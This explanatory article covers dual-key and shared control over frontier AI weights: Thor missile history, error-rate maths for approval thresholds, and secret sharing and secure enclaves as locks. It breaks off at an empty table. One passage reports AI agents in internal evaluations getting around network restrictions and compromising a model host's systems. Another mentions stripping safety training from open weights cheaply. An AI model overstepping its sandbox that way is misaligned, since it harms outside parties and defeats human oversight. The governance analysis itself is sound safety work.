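# Shared and dual-key control over the weights and release of frontier AI models

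## What it means to share control of a frontier model

Shared control of an AI model means that certain actions with the model require the consent of more than one party. It matters most for frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Usually one company trains such a model and decides alone who may use it and on what terms. Under a dual-key arrangement, the smallest form of shared control, two separate parties must consent to an action. They may be companies that paid for the training together, a company and a government, two governments, or a company's management and a body outside its chain of command. The term "dual-key" comes from American-built nuclear missiles stationed in Britain from the late 1950s. A model is harder to control this way than a missile because it has no fixed location and anyone who obtains it can copy it.

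### Weights, deployment and release

A developer controls its model mainly by controlling the files that contain its weights, the numerical parameters that, according to the law and policy site Just Security, encode what the model has learned during training. Anyone with a usable copy and enough computing power can run the model. Training takes an enormous amount of computing, but copying the weights takes almost none. An army notices a missing missile, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so a company may learn only months later, or never, that somebody else has them.

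Control of physical goods depends on being able to find and count them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that export controls work reasonably well when the controlled object is material and traceable. Model weights outside their owner's data centre are not material or traceable.

Much therefore depends on whether the weights leave the developer. Deployment means putting a model to use, inside the developer or for customers, while the developer keeps the weights. Customers of a hosted model send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. An open-weight release means publishing the weights for download. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can still do after deployment: watch how people use the model, limit the rate of requests, cut off a user, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. The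 host can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The new holder can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new data), remove its safeguards, build it into an autonomous agent, and pass the result on. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. A safety test of the published model is therefore weak evidence about the versions that other people make from it.

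The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that developers cannot recall model weights once they have released them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. It deliberately fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, and published it. Hundreds of versions without the guardrails have appeared since. OpenAI may well have judged the risk correctly, but it could not have withdrawn the weights if it had been wrong.

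The permanence of a release does not always justify requiring a second key. Open weights let people run models privately, adapt them to neglected languages and study them independently. Toh and Jain accept the loss of control for weak models, where the worst outcome is limited, but object to it for frontier models. A hosted deployment is not fully reversible either, because a company can switch off the service but cannot undo what customers have already done with it. Theft of the weights is as permanent as their release, but happens without anyone at the company choosing it. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a US House bill from the office of Representative Trahan, lists the exfiltration of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, alongside loss of control of the model.

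### Which decisions can need a second consent

Release gets most of the attention, but many earlier choices shape it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. A second party's consent could be required for any of the following.

| Decision | What it involves | Can the holders reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Making the model more capable or changing its behaviour | Yes, if they keep the earlier version |
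| Copying or moving weights | Placing a copy in another data centre, company or country | Only while every copy remains in known hands |
| Internal use | Running the model inside the developer, for research or as an agent | They can stop it, but its effects may remain |
| Hosted deployment | Serving customers from the developer's own machines | They can withdraw the service, but not what users have done with it |
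| Open-weight release | Publishing the weights for download | No |
| Shutdown | Ending use of the model, perhaps deleting the weights | Yes, unless they delete the last copy |

Proposals differ in how much of this table they cover. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, define "shared model governance" broadly, as requiring all parties to agree before a model can be trained or run. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give an outside supervisor power over only three actions: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing, releasing a model above a stated capability level, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox (a closed test environment). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint project of allied countries and treats moving the weights as a separate choice. The project could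 transfer the weights to licensed bodies in each country, or keep them and offer only hosted access.

Internal use is easy to leave out because customers don't see it. Yet the incident that Rosenbacke and colleagues discuss at greatest length happened during internal use. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident involved no release and no customers, so a key that covered only publication would not have applied.

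Shutdown differs from the rest of the table because, if stopping a dangerous model required two consents, either party could keep it running by withholding theirs. A designer would normally let either party halt the model alone and require both consents only for restarting it or for deleting weights that both had paid for.

### Three strengths of key

A key here is a party's power to give or withhold consent that an action needs, and that party is the key holder. A holder who can stop what the others want has a veto. Keys vary widely in what happens when someone acts without the holder's consent.

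The weakest form of shared control is a promise or an internal procedure. A company may announce that it will release no model until its safety committee approves, but it can later rewrite the procedure, replace the committee's members or grant an exception. Such a commitment still has some use, because it takes little effort to make and, if public, makes a breach visible. Rosenbacke and colleagues would start here, with each laboratory publishing who holds which power, then move to contracts that give an outsider a veto, and finally to laws that make the arrangement last.

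A contract or a statute gives the holder an enforceable right, so the holder can ask a court to forbid a release, or a regulator can impose penalties. This works if the court acts in time and can enforce its order against the party concerned. Once the weights are public, a court may award compensation but cannot recover them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a related case in which Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but military users allegedly used them anyway. A licence binds downloaders rather than a fellow key holder, but legal remedies are limited in much the same way.

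A technical lock blocks an action unless the required parties consent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training and the model cannot be used outside approved environments until an oversight body supplies a decryption key. Other designs divide a cryptographic key into shares (secret sharing) or run the model in a protected part of a processor (a secure enclave). The paper acknowledges that model locking does not prevent misuse inside the approved environment, where the model already runs. Locks also need a contract or law to establish who should hold the keys and what the holders owe each other.

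### The Thor missiles

British politicians argued over these differences decades ago. In February 1958 the defence minister, Duncan Sandys, announced an agreement to deploy American Thor missiles in eastern England. According to Hansard (1958), the official record of Parliament, Royal Air Force crews would operate the missiles, the nuclear warheads would stay in American custody, and a launch would need "a joint positive decision of both Governments". Heritage Calling's *Protect and Survive* (2012) describes how, at the missile sites, a British officer held the key that activated the missile and an American officer held the key that activated the warhead.

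The two keys ensured only that neither government could fire an armed Thor from British soil without the other. Either could prevent a launch by doing nothing, but could not compel one. A minister later drew this distinction when he told a colleague that he was talking about a finger on the safety catch and not on the trigger (Hansard, 1981).

In 1962 an RAF technician servicing an inert missile found that a British key turned the American lock. A check found the same fault in one other lock, and the authorities changed all of them. David Owen, a former foreign secretary, disclosed this to the Commons in 1983 (Hansard, *Cruise Missiles*). He added that no single person could have seized control, because a launch also required manual work at the pad and the control trailer normally held four RAF men and one American. Margaret Thatcher, then prime minister, acknowledged mechanical faults in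 a letter to Owen but held that "the essential principle of two-man operation was preserved" (Thatcher, 1983).

Requiring two people to act together guards against a rogue individual. It guards less well against one government acting without the other, because the two people may both answer to the same government. Lord Whaddon pointed this out in a House of Lords exchange in Hansard (1983), noting that American practice already required two officers to launch, but both were American. Requiring two signatures inside one AI company has the same limitation. It can catch a careless or dishonest employee, but it gives nobody outside the company a say.

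By then the dispute concerned American cruise missiles, which Britain had agreed to host without a second lock. The government relied on an understanding from 1951 and 1952 that the use of American bases in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision. In Hansard (1983), David Penhaligon, an opposition member, objected that a president could still fire the missiles whatever London decided, and he wanted the prime minister to have "a physical 'No'". The armed forces minister, Peter Blaker, answered that the understanding meant more than consultation. He said the United States had offered a dual key if Britain bought the missiles and supplied the crews, which would have required hundreds of millions of pounds and well over 1,000 additional service personnel. The government chose to rely on the existing understanding, which was cheaper but gave Britain weaker control. Blaker also noted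 that people used the term "dual key" for arrangements with no physical lock, where one country owned the missile and the other the warhead. The term alone therefore does not show how strong each party's control is, whether over missiles or AI models.

### Being informed is not holding a key

Rosenbacke and colleagues do not count the ability to warn, audit or publish as control. By that standard, outsiders currently control very little. The paper argues that at most laboratories they can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. In September 2026, Anthropic promised independent evaluators the same access as employees, which would let them see its decisions. To share control, it would also have had to let them halt a decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks for infrastructure that would make outside authorities aware of certain internal deployments,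 which would also give them information but not control.

Both kinds of power appeared in the United States in 2026. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a voluntary government preview of new models. According to the Center for American Progress, an export-control order forced Anthropic models out of public access, and so worked as a veto.

A key holder who cannot see the test results, or who gets them the evening before a launch, can only approve or refuse it blindly.

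### Why share control, and why not

The most common argument for shared control is that it could prevent rash releases. Özcan and colleagues object that the decision to publish weights rests solely on the developer's judgement, with no shared standard to guide it. Commercial pressure may lead a developer to interpret its own test results too favourably, and a second holder with different incentives might not make the same mistake.

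Another argument for shared control is that it could help prevent a seizure of power. A company, a faction within it or a government that alone controlled a far superior model could turn it against rivals or the public. It could do so without releasing the model, so a second key meant to prevent this has to cover internal use, and its holder has to be someone the first party cannot dismiss.

Partners also have reasons to guard against each other. Reuel and colleagues mention actors who invest jointly in one model but each have their own requirements for its training, and state-backed institutes that want to collaborate across borders. Unless each partner holds a key over copying and further training, one could take the weights and continue alone on its own terms. Insider theft calls for a similar safeguard, but it must be a technical lock, because a thief will ignore a rule. If no employee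 can decrypt the weights alone, bribing one employee is not enough to steal them.

These aims need different arrangements. A contractual veto over publication helps against a rash release but hardly helps against theft or a secret internal project.

Shared control also has drawbacks. Getting a second consent takes time, and competitors may not wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a laboratory that pauses while others continue could lose years of work without making the world safer. Delay can itself be dangerous if both holders must approve an urgent security fix. A holder can also refuse consent to a sound deployment until the other side grants something unrelated, such as money or a political concession, and can demand more when the delay does more harm. Sharing control can blur responsibility, since each party may check less carefully because it counts on the other, and each can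 blame the other after an accident. For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person on the record for every consequential decision. This would suit a dual-key arrangement, with one person named for each key.

### When the keys do not turn together

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, train a model together. Their contract requires both companies to consent before any customer uses the model or anyone publishes the weights. Alder wants an open-weight release. Birch will accept only a hosted service, which Alder rejects because it would run in Birch's data centres. While they argue, the model stays on its servers and no customer can use it. This is the default outcome, which is what happens to the model until the key holders agree. If the disagreement lasts and no plan gets both companies' consent, they are in deadlock.

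If one clause is changed so that a hosted service opens after sixty days unless the two companies agree otherwise, each company still has one key. But Birch only has to wait, so in practice Alder can no longer refuse the hosted service.

With a third key holder, the contract could require consent from any two of the three. This 2-of-3 threshold (in general k-of-n, or k consents from n holders) would make deadlock less likely, and no holder would have a veto any more. The contract could also include an override, a power to act without a consent that is normally required, for instance to restrict the model in an emergency. An override would give its holder more control than their keys alone.

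## How a second key changes the chance of a wrong decision

A second key makes every release harder, including releases that would do no harm. Alder and Birch can therefore err by releasing an unsafe model (a wrong release) or by holding back a safe one (a wrong block). A model is "safe" here if publishing it would do more good than harm. The effect of a second key depends on how often each company misjudges a model, how often both misjudge the same one, and whether both are trying to get the answer right.

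### Error rates under each rule

We assume for now that both companies want the right decision and err independently, so a mistake by Alder makes a mistake by Birch no more likely. Each holder approves an unsafe model with probability *a* and refuses a safe one with probability *b*. In the example below, *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

When both must approve a release, an unsafe model gets out with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Both approve a safe model with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so they wrongly block it with probability 0.19.

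When either keyholder can release a model alone, an unsafe model stays unreleased only if both refuse it. The probability of that is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which leaves a 0.36 chance of a wrong release. The probability that both refuse a safe model is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The same reasoning covers any k-of-n threshold. If each of n holders approves with probability x, the chance that at least k of them approve is the sum, for j from k to n, of

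C(n, j) × x^j × (1 − x)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j holders out of n. Setting x to *a* gives the rate of wrong releases. Setting x to 1 − *b* gives the chance that a safe model gets through, and subtracting that from 1 gives the rate of wrong blocks. Under a 2-of-3 rule, exactly two holders approve an unsafe model with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096 and all three do so with probability 0.008, which makes 0.104. At least two refuse a safe model with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

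| Rule | Wrong release (unsafe model) | Wrong block (safe model) |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Both of two must agree | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Either of two may release | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Two of three | 0.104 | 0.028 |
| All of three | 0.008 | 0.271 |

With two holders, each rule makes one kind of error less likely but the other more likely. A two-of-three rule makes both less likely than a single key does, because two holders can outvote a third who is mistaken in either direction. But it requires a third competent evaluator with full access to the model.

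### When the holders rely on the same evidence

Independent error is a strong assumption, because Birch may run the same benchmarks as Alder, hire the same outside testers, or read Alder's report. The correlation ρ measures how far the two holders err together. It is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they always make the same mistakes, in which case the second key has no effect on the chance of a wrong decision. For any ρ, the chance that both approve an unsafe model is *a*² + ρ*a*(1 − *a*). With ρ at 0.5 this is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, three times the rate for independent holders. The chance that both approve a safe model rises from 0.81 to 0.855, so the rate of wrong blocks falls from 0.19 to 0.145.

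Holders who share their evidence also disagree less often. The second holder may be repeating the first one's mistakes even when a low number of disputes suggests that the arrangement is working smoothly.

The correlation between the two companies' errors need not be the same for safe and unsafe models. If both use tests that don't check for some dangerous ability, both will miss it, yet they will still disagree by chance about harmless models. With a correlation of 0.5 for unsafe models only, the rate of wrong releases is 0.12 and the rate of wrong blocks is 0.19. Alder and Birch would then have weaker protection against unsafe releases, but would wrongly block as many safe models as if their errors were independent.

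### When a second key is worth its cost

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 50 (5%) are unsafe. A single keyholder wrongly releases 10 of those and wrongly blocks 95 of the 950 safe ones. Requiring two keys with independent errors cuts wrong releases to 2 but raises wrong blocks to an expected 180.5. The second key prevents 8 wrong releases but adds 85.5 wrong blocks, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong release is more than about 10.7 times (85.5 / 8) as harmful as a wrong block.

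In general, let u be the share of unsafe models, L the cost of a wrong release and C the cost of a wrong block. The second key pays when

u × *a*(1 − *a*) × L > (1 − u) × *b*(1 − *b*) × C

The required ratio depends heavily on u, the share of models that are unsafe. If u is 1%, a wrong release must be about 56 times as harmful as a wrong block to justify the second key. If u is 20%, 2.25 times is enough. If the holders' errors are equally correlated on safe and unsafe models, the ratio stays at 10.7, because the correlation reduces the second key's benefit and harm in the same proportion. But at ρ = 0.5 the second key prevents only 4 wrong releases per 1,000 models, and the holders still have to pay for a complete second evaluation. If only the errors on unsafe models have this correlation, the required ratio doubles to about 21.

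For open-weight models the ratio may well be high, because Alder and Birch can reconsider a block but not a release. The harm from a wrong release also depends on what people can already download. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 that the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below its closed frontier model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. If equally capable weights are already public, holding back one more set prevents less harm. *Beyond the Binary* notes that even the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ substantially in capability and risk, and opposes a single rule for all of them. The arithmetic supports that view, since a second key could be worthwhile for only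 some of a company's models.

### Hierarchies, polyarchies and committees

Economists studied this trade-off in the 1980s. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) examined how an organisation's structure combines individuals' errors in accepting bad projects and rejecting good ones. They compared a hierarchy, where a project needs approval at every level, with a polyarchy, where any one unit can approve it. With two key holders, these are the both-must-agree and either-may-release rules. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) added committees, which approve a project when at least k of n members agree.

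These forms also require different amounts of evaluation. In a hierarchy, the second reviewer sees only what the first has passed. This saves little work in the example, since the first holder passes 865 of the 1,000 models. In a polyarchy, the second reviewer sees only the 135 that the first refused. In a committee, all members evaluate every project at once, which takes the most work but causes the least delay. Sah and Stiglitz note that delay can reduce a project's value when competitors are racing for the same prize, such as a patent. Developers of frontier models face similar competition.

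Majority rule is optimal when committee members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, and the average project breaks even. If the projects get worse, the committee should require more approvals. The required number should also rise as the committee grows, but by less than one for each new member.

For three holders with the error rates above and 5% unsafe models, two-of-three is the best rule under their formula if a wrong release is between about 1.3 and 48 times as bad as a wrong block. All three should have to agree only if it is more than 48 times as bad. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, likewise found that pure hierarchies and polyarchies usually perform worse than some other structure. So if a competent third holder is available, giving everyone a veto makes sense only for models whose release could do very great harm.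 A model that could help someone build a biological weapon may meet that test.

Sah and Stiglitz assumed that all members share the same goal, differ only in judgement, and communicate nothing except approval or disapproval. Alder and Birch could exchange their test results and reasons, but they may not share a goal.

### The unilateralist's curse and its mirror image

Across the industry, the rule for releasing a given capability is closer to a polyarchy, because several developers may have comparable models and each can publish its own. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models situations of this kind. Each of N agents estimates the value of an initiative to everyone, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the initiative is harmful and each agent has a probability p of misjudging it as beneficial,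 at least one will act with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. This probability approaches 1 as N grows. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 and a true value of −1, the chance of a mistaken action is about 50% with four agents.

In this model, the person with the most optimistic estimate decides, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high even though nobody is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who imported European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so, but it took only one person who expected little harm.

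A dual-key arrangement at one company has a limited effect on risk across the industry. If four developers can each publish an equally dangerous model, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one publishes is 59%. If one of them adopts a second key and lowers its own chance to 4%, the overall chance falls only to 51%.

The curse also works in reverse. When any one party can block an initiative, the party with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and too few good initiatives go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues call the two cases formally equivalent, "with merely the sign reversed", and cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. If five key holders must all agree, the chance of a wrong release falls to 0.03%, but the holders block 41% of safe models.

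Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in either situation become less willing to act alone. The agents can share data and reasoning, accept a majority vote, or follow an institution that has authority over the matter. In the simulation with five agents, a majority vote came close to the best possible result. Agents who cannot communicate can still discount their own opinion. Under one set of assumptions, each of two agents who could act alone should do so only if the estimated value is above 0.54, rather than above zero. Because the model is symmetric, each of two veto holders should refuse only if the estimate is below −0.54.

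Bostrom and colleagues concede that, historically, mavericks and whistleblowers often did good by acting against the majority. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its criticism on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have been too conformist for other reasons. Applied to model release, the objection is that u, the share of harmful initiatives, is usually low. That would support easy release for most models. It is less relevant to the few whose release could do enormous damage, because a long record of mostly good initiatives does not show how harmful the worst ones are.

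### Voting against one's own evidence

A veto makes a difference only when everyone else has approved, and a careful holder may take this into account. In the example, if Birch's own tests suggest that a model is unsafe, the chance that it is unsafe is about 30%. Once Birch learns that Alder independently approved the model, the chance falls to 8.6%. Refusal is then right only if a wrong release does at least 10.7 times as much harm as a wrong block, which is also the ratio at which the second key becomes worth having.

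This reasoning can fail when each key holder relies on the other. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, modelled jurors who know that under a unanimity rule their vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, and who may therefore vote to convict against their own evidence. Unanimity can then produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. Similarly, two key holders might approve a release that both privately doubted.

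*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested the theory with groups of three and six people. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their private information indicated innocence. Group decisions matched the theory less well than individual votes did, so the experiment is stronger evidence that people vote against their own information than that groups decide as the theory predicts. The two key holders can limit the problem by writing down their separate test results before either learns the other's verdict. They can still change their minds afterwards, but the written results prevent anyone from mistaking a deferential approval for independent evidence.

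### Less care when someone else also checks

So far *a* has stayed at 0.2 however many people check. In practice, people may check less carefully when they share the task. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated system alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's result to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the two partners did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as well as people working alone, and two partners together did better than one person.

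A drop of that size would undo most of the benefit for Alder and Birch. If each caught 25% fewer unsafe models, its miss rate would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, and together they would wrongly release 16% of unsafe models instead of 4%. At a miss rate of about 45% each, the two would do no better than a single attentive holder. Relying on a machine can make people less attentive too, just as relying on a colleague can. Gizmodo reported on a study in which workers inspecting circuit boards spotted fewer defects if they believed a competent robot had already checked the boards.

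Hospitals have long used a rule similar to dual-key control, often requiring two nurses to verify a high-risk medicine before giving it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that some of these checks are independent, while in others one nurse prompts the other to confirm. A signature on the form does not show which kind of check took place. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors had been made but had not yet reached the patient when the nurses did their double check, and the check stopped none of them. In 14 cases the nurses went over the incorrect step together and did not notice the mistake.

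The wider evidence from hospitals is mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found that double checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of missed doses, but it also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most of the studies in that review did not establish whether the checks were independent, so they show that formally requiring a second check may achieve little, but they do not show how much an independent check would help.

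Nuclear security experts have debated a similar question. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards at a nuclear site could make it less secure, because one fault can disable several safeguards at once, guards may leave the work to each other, and managers who feel protected may take greater risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three reasons. *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, argued that such concerns show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Similarly, the possibility that key holders will take less care is a reason to make each one answerable for its own verdict, and it counts against a second key only if nobody can do that.

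### Refusing or approving for gain

A holder may also decide for reasons unrelated to safety. Birch might refuse a safe model because it competes with one of Birch's products, or because refusing gives Birch bargaining power (how much depends on what happens to the model in the meantime). If Birch refuses 30% of all models for such reasons, whatever its tests show, the rate of wrong releases falls from 4% to 2.8%. But the rate of wrong blocks rises from 19% to 43%, and a wrong release must now be about 37 times as bad as a wrong block for Birch's key to be worth having.

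Birch might instead approve everything, perhaps because it receives a share of the revenue. The table shows the extreme cases, giving the rate of wrong releases first and the rate of wrong blocks second.

| Rule | All holders honest | One always refuses | One always approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two must agree | 0.04 / 0.19 | 0 / 1 | 0.2 / 0.1 |
| Either of two may release | 0.36 / 0.01 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 1 / 0 |
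| Two of three | 0.104 / 0.028 | 0.04 / 0.19 | 0.36 / 0.01 |

Under a two-of-three rule, one holder who always refuses cannot block a release, because the other two can still release a model together. But if one holder approves everything, either of the others can release a model alone, and wrong releases become more common than with a single honest key. If there are two keys and both are required, a holder who always refuses stops every release, while one who always approves only reduces the protection to that of a single key. Projects with many members can choose a threshold in between, such as two-thirds.

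Requiring two keys cannot lead to more wrong releases than the stricter holder would make alone, as long as sharing control does not make that holder less careful. This is true whatever the holders' motives and however much their errors correlate. The break-even ratio of 10.7 is much less robust because it assumes that both holders are honest and equally skilled.

Dishonest approval is hard to detect from the votes. *When Consensus Acquits* considers courts in which someone may have captured the judges, and concludes that a unanimous vote to convict can then be weaker evidence of guilt than a divided one. Under a two-key rule every release is unanimous, so the vote never shows whether one holder pressured the other. A holder's record over time is slightly more informative. At the rates above, an honest holder would refuse about 13.5% of models and would have about a 1 in 18 chance of approving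 20 in a row. A company that releases two or three frontier models a year would need most of a decade to reach 20 approvals.

### Choosing the holders

A second holder is most useful when it is likely to catch what the first one misses. It needs its own tests and staff, and access to the model itself as well as to the developer's report. The holders should still talk to each other. Bostrom and colleagues treat sharing data and reasoning as a first defence against the curse, and Birch needs to know about a danger that only Alder has found. But the holders lose independence when one adopts the other's conclusion, so they should share their findings after each has reached its own.

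A weak evaluator can make the decision worse even if it is honest and independent. If Birch approved 40% of unsafe models and refused 20% of safe ones, its key would be worth adding only if a wrong release were more than 28.5 times as bad as a wrong block.

It is harder to find a second keyholder whose interests do not bias its decision. A partner that earns money from each release has the same reason as the developer to overlook a problem, and a direct competitor has a reason to invent one. An outside evaluator on a fixed fee avoids both incentives, but may hesitate to refuse if the developer decides whether to hire it again. A keyholder whose income and appointment do not depend on its decision would be better placed, although it may still refuse too often if people blame it for accidents and never for delays.

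Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among only those able to carry out an initiative can be biased in its favour, because people who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the means. Two frontier developers holding keys over each other's releases would have this bias, since both chose to build such models. They also question whether a party that intends to go ahead whatever the result should get a vote. If Birch keeps a usable copy of the weights and would publish it even if the decision went against release, its key restrains only Alder.

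## Locking weights so that no holder can use them alone

Technical locks are meant to ensure that neither Alder nor Birch has a usable copy of the weights. They work by encrypting the weights, dividing them between the holders, or keeping them in hardware that blocks their export.

A lock on moving the weights stops a holder from taking a usable copy to other machines, and so from publishing it. This is enough if Alder and Birch are content for both to use the model and only want to prevent either from releasing it alone. If either fears that the other will use the model in secret, they also need a lock on running it, which stops a holder from getting answers out of the model even on the holder's own machines.

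### Two people for every access

The simplest lock is an access rule enforced by software. The developer keeps the weights in a store that no employee can open alone. An engineer who needs them files a request, and a second authorised person approves or refuses it. If the request is approved, the store grants access for a limited time and records both names. This takes staff time but no extra computing power, and it uses ordinary security tools. In May 2025, when Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4, it announced that it used two-party authorisation for access to model weights. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold them, which makes such large files slower to steal.

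Requiring two approvals from within one company gives outsiders no say. Alder could let a Birch employee give the second approval, but Alder's administrators would still run the store and could change its settings or read the disks directly. The rule also applies mainly to people. A hosted service has to load the weights whenever a server starts, so its software usually has standing permission to read them. Someone who can alter that software may not need a second approval to get the weights.

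### Sharing the key to encrypted weights

With encryption, the holders no longer have to trust whoever runs the store. They encrypt the weights with a random key and divide that key among themselves. The encrypted file may be a terabyte, and anyone can keep a copy, but the key is typically only 32 bytes. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published secret sharing, the standard method for dividing a key. It relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a line.

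Suppose the key is 5, and Alder, Birch and an outside evaluator want any two of them to be able to restore it. They calculate modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. A random slope, here 3, gives the line 5 + 3x. Alder receives its value at x = 1, which is 8, Birch its value at x = 2, which is 11, and the evaluator its value at x = 3, which is 14. The key is the value at x = 0, which nobody receives.

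If Alder and Birch pool their shares, they find that the line rises by 11 − 8 = 3 per step, so one step back from 8 is 5. Alder and the evaluator find a rise of 6 over two steps, which is also 3 per step, and get 5. Birch and the evaluator go back two steps from 11 and get 11 − 6 = 5.

From one share, Alder knows only that the key plus the slope leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. A key of 0 with a slope of 8 fits this, and so does a key of 12 with a slope of 13, since they add up to 25. Each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one slope. Since every slope was equally likely, Alder has no reason to prefer one key to another, and more computing power would not help. The same holds for the other two shares, because 17 is a prime number. With ordinary whole numbers and a positive slope, Alder would have learned that the key was below 8.

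For a higher threshold k, the holders replace the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1, a curve that k points determine but k − 1 points do not. Real systems use a prime larger than any possible key. Dividing or restoring a key takes a fraction of a second. Organisations have long protected backup and master keys this way.

The choice of threshold also affects the risk of loss and theft. If each holder has an independent 5% chance of losing its share, a 2-of-2 lock has a 9.75% chance of leaving the weights permanently encrypted. Under a 2-of-3 rule the chance is only 0.7%, because two holders would have to lose their shares. But a 2-of-3 rule makes theft easier. If a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each share, the chance of getting at least two is 0.7%, compared with 0.25% under a 2-of-2 rule.

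The scheme is most vulnerable when someone creates or restores the key. Whoever picks the key and calculates the shares knows it, so holders who distrust each other should generate the shares jointly, without the whole key ever existing in one place. Restoring the key is risky if one holder sees the other's share first. Suppose Birch sees Alder's 8 and then hands over 12 instead of 11. Alder calculates a slope of 4 and a key of 4, which doesn't open the weights, while Birch uses its real share to calculate the correct key, 5. Verifiable secret sharing lets each holder check the shares that others submit. But even if every share is genuine, secret sharing alone controls only the first opening, because whoever assembles the key can keep it, open the weights again later and publish them.

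### Enclaves that wait for signatures

To avoid this, the holders can have a secure enclave assemble the key, so that none of them sees it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes enclave hardware that encrypts memory with keys the machine's operator never has and detects tampering with that memory. The hardware also signs a measurement of the software it has loaded, so that someone elsewhere can check what is running before trusting it, a process called attestation.

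Alder and Birch would first agree on a program and calculate its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. The program loads the encrypted weights, waits for both companies' signatures, answers requests and has no function for writing the weights out. A server starts the program in an enclave, and the processor signs a statement containing the fingerprint of what it loaded. Each company compares that fingerprint with the one it calculated and, if they match, sends its key share through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The enclave combines the shares to restore the key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests. When the approvals expire, it erases the key and stops unless both companies sign again.

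The program also determines what each company's consent covers. It could require both signatures to start the model but allow either company to stop it. Neither can change these rules alone, because a new version has a new fingerprint and the other company can withhold its share from it. However, each company needs engineers who can read and rebuild the code, or it will be approving a program it does not understand.

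In 2025, Reuel and colleagues still described shared control through enclaves as hypothetical and called for demonstrations. The Future of Life Institute and a partner have built a proof of concept for a related case, where an owner lends a model to run on the borrower's machines. The owner wants to keep the weights hidden from the borrower, receive trustworthy figures on how much computing is done, and have an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove. Two co-owners could adapt this design by splitting the owner's decryption key between them.

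### What enclaves cost

Chip makers already sell hardware with these protections, and several teams have measured how much they slow language models. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that NVIDIA's H100 chips lost 4–8% of their throughput (the amount of text they produce per second). Llama 2 models running in enclaves on ordinary Intel processors lost less than 10% of throughput, and delays grew by less than 20%. *EnclaveX* (2026) found high overhead on the newer H200 for short inputs and small batches of requests, but the overhead shrank as either grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable loss of throughput, but with the protection on, the larger of its two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

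The newest of these figures come from Asad and Grunseid, who in June 2026 tested a server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips, both with and without protection.

| Task | B200 chips used | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
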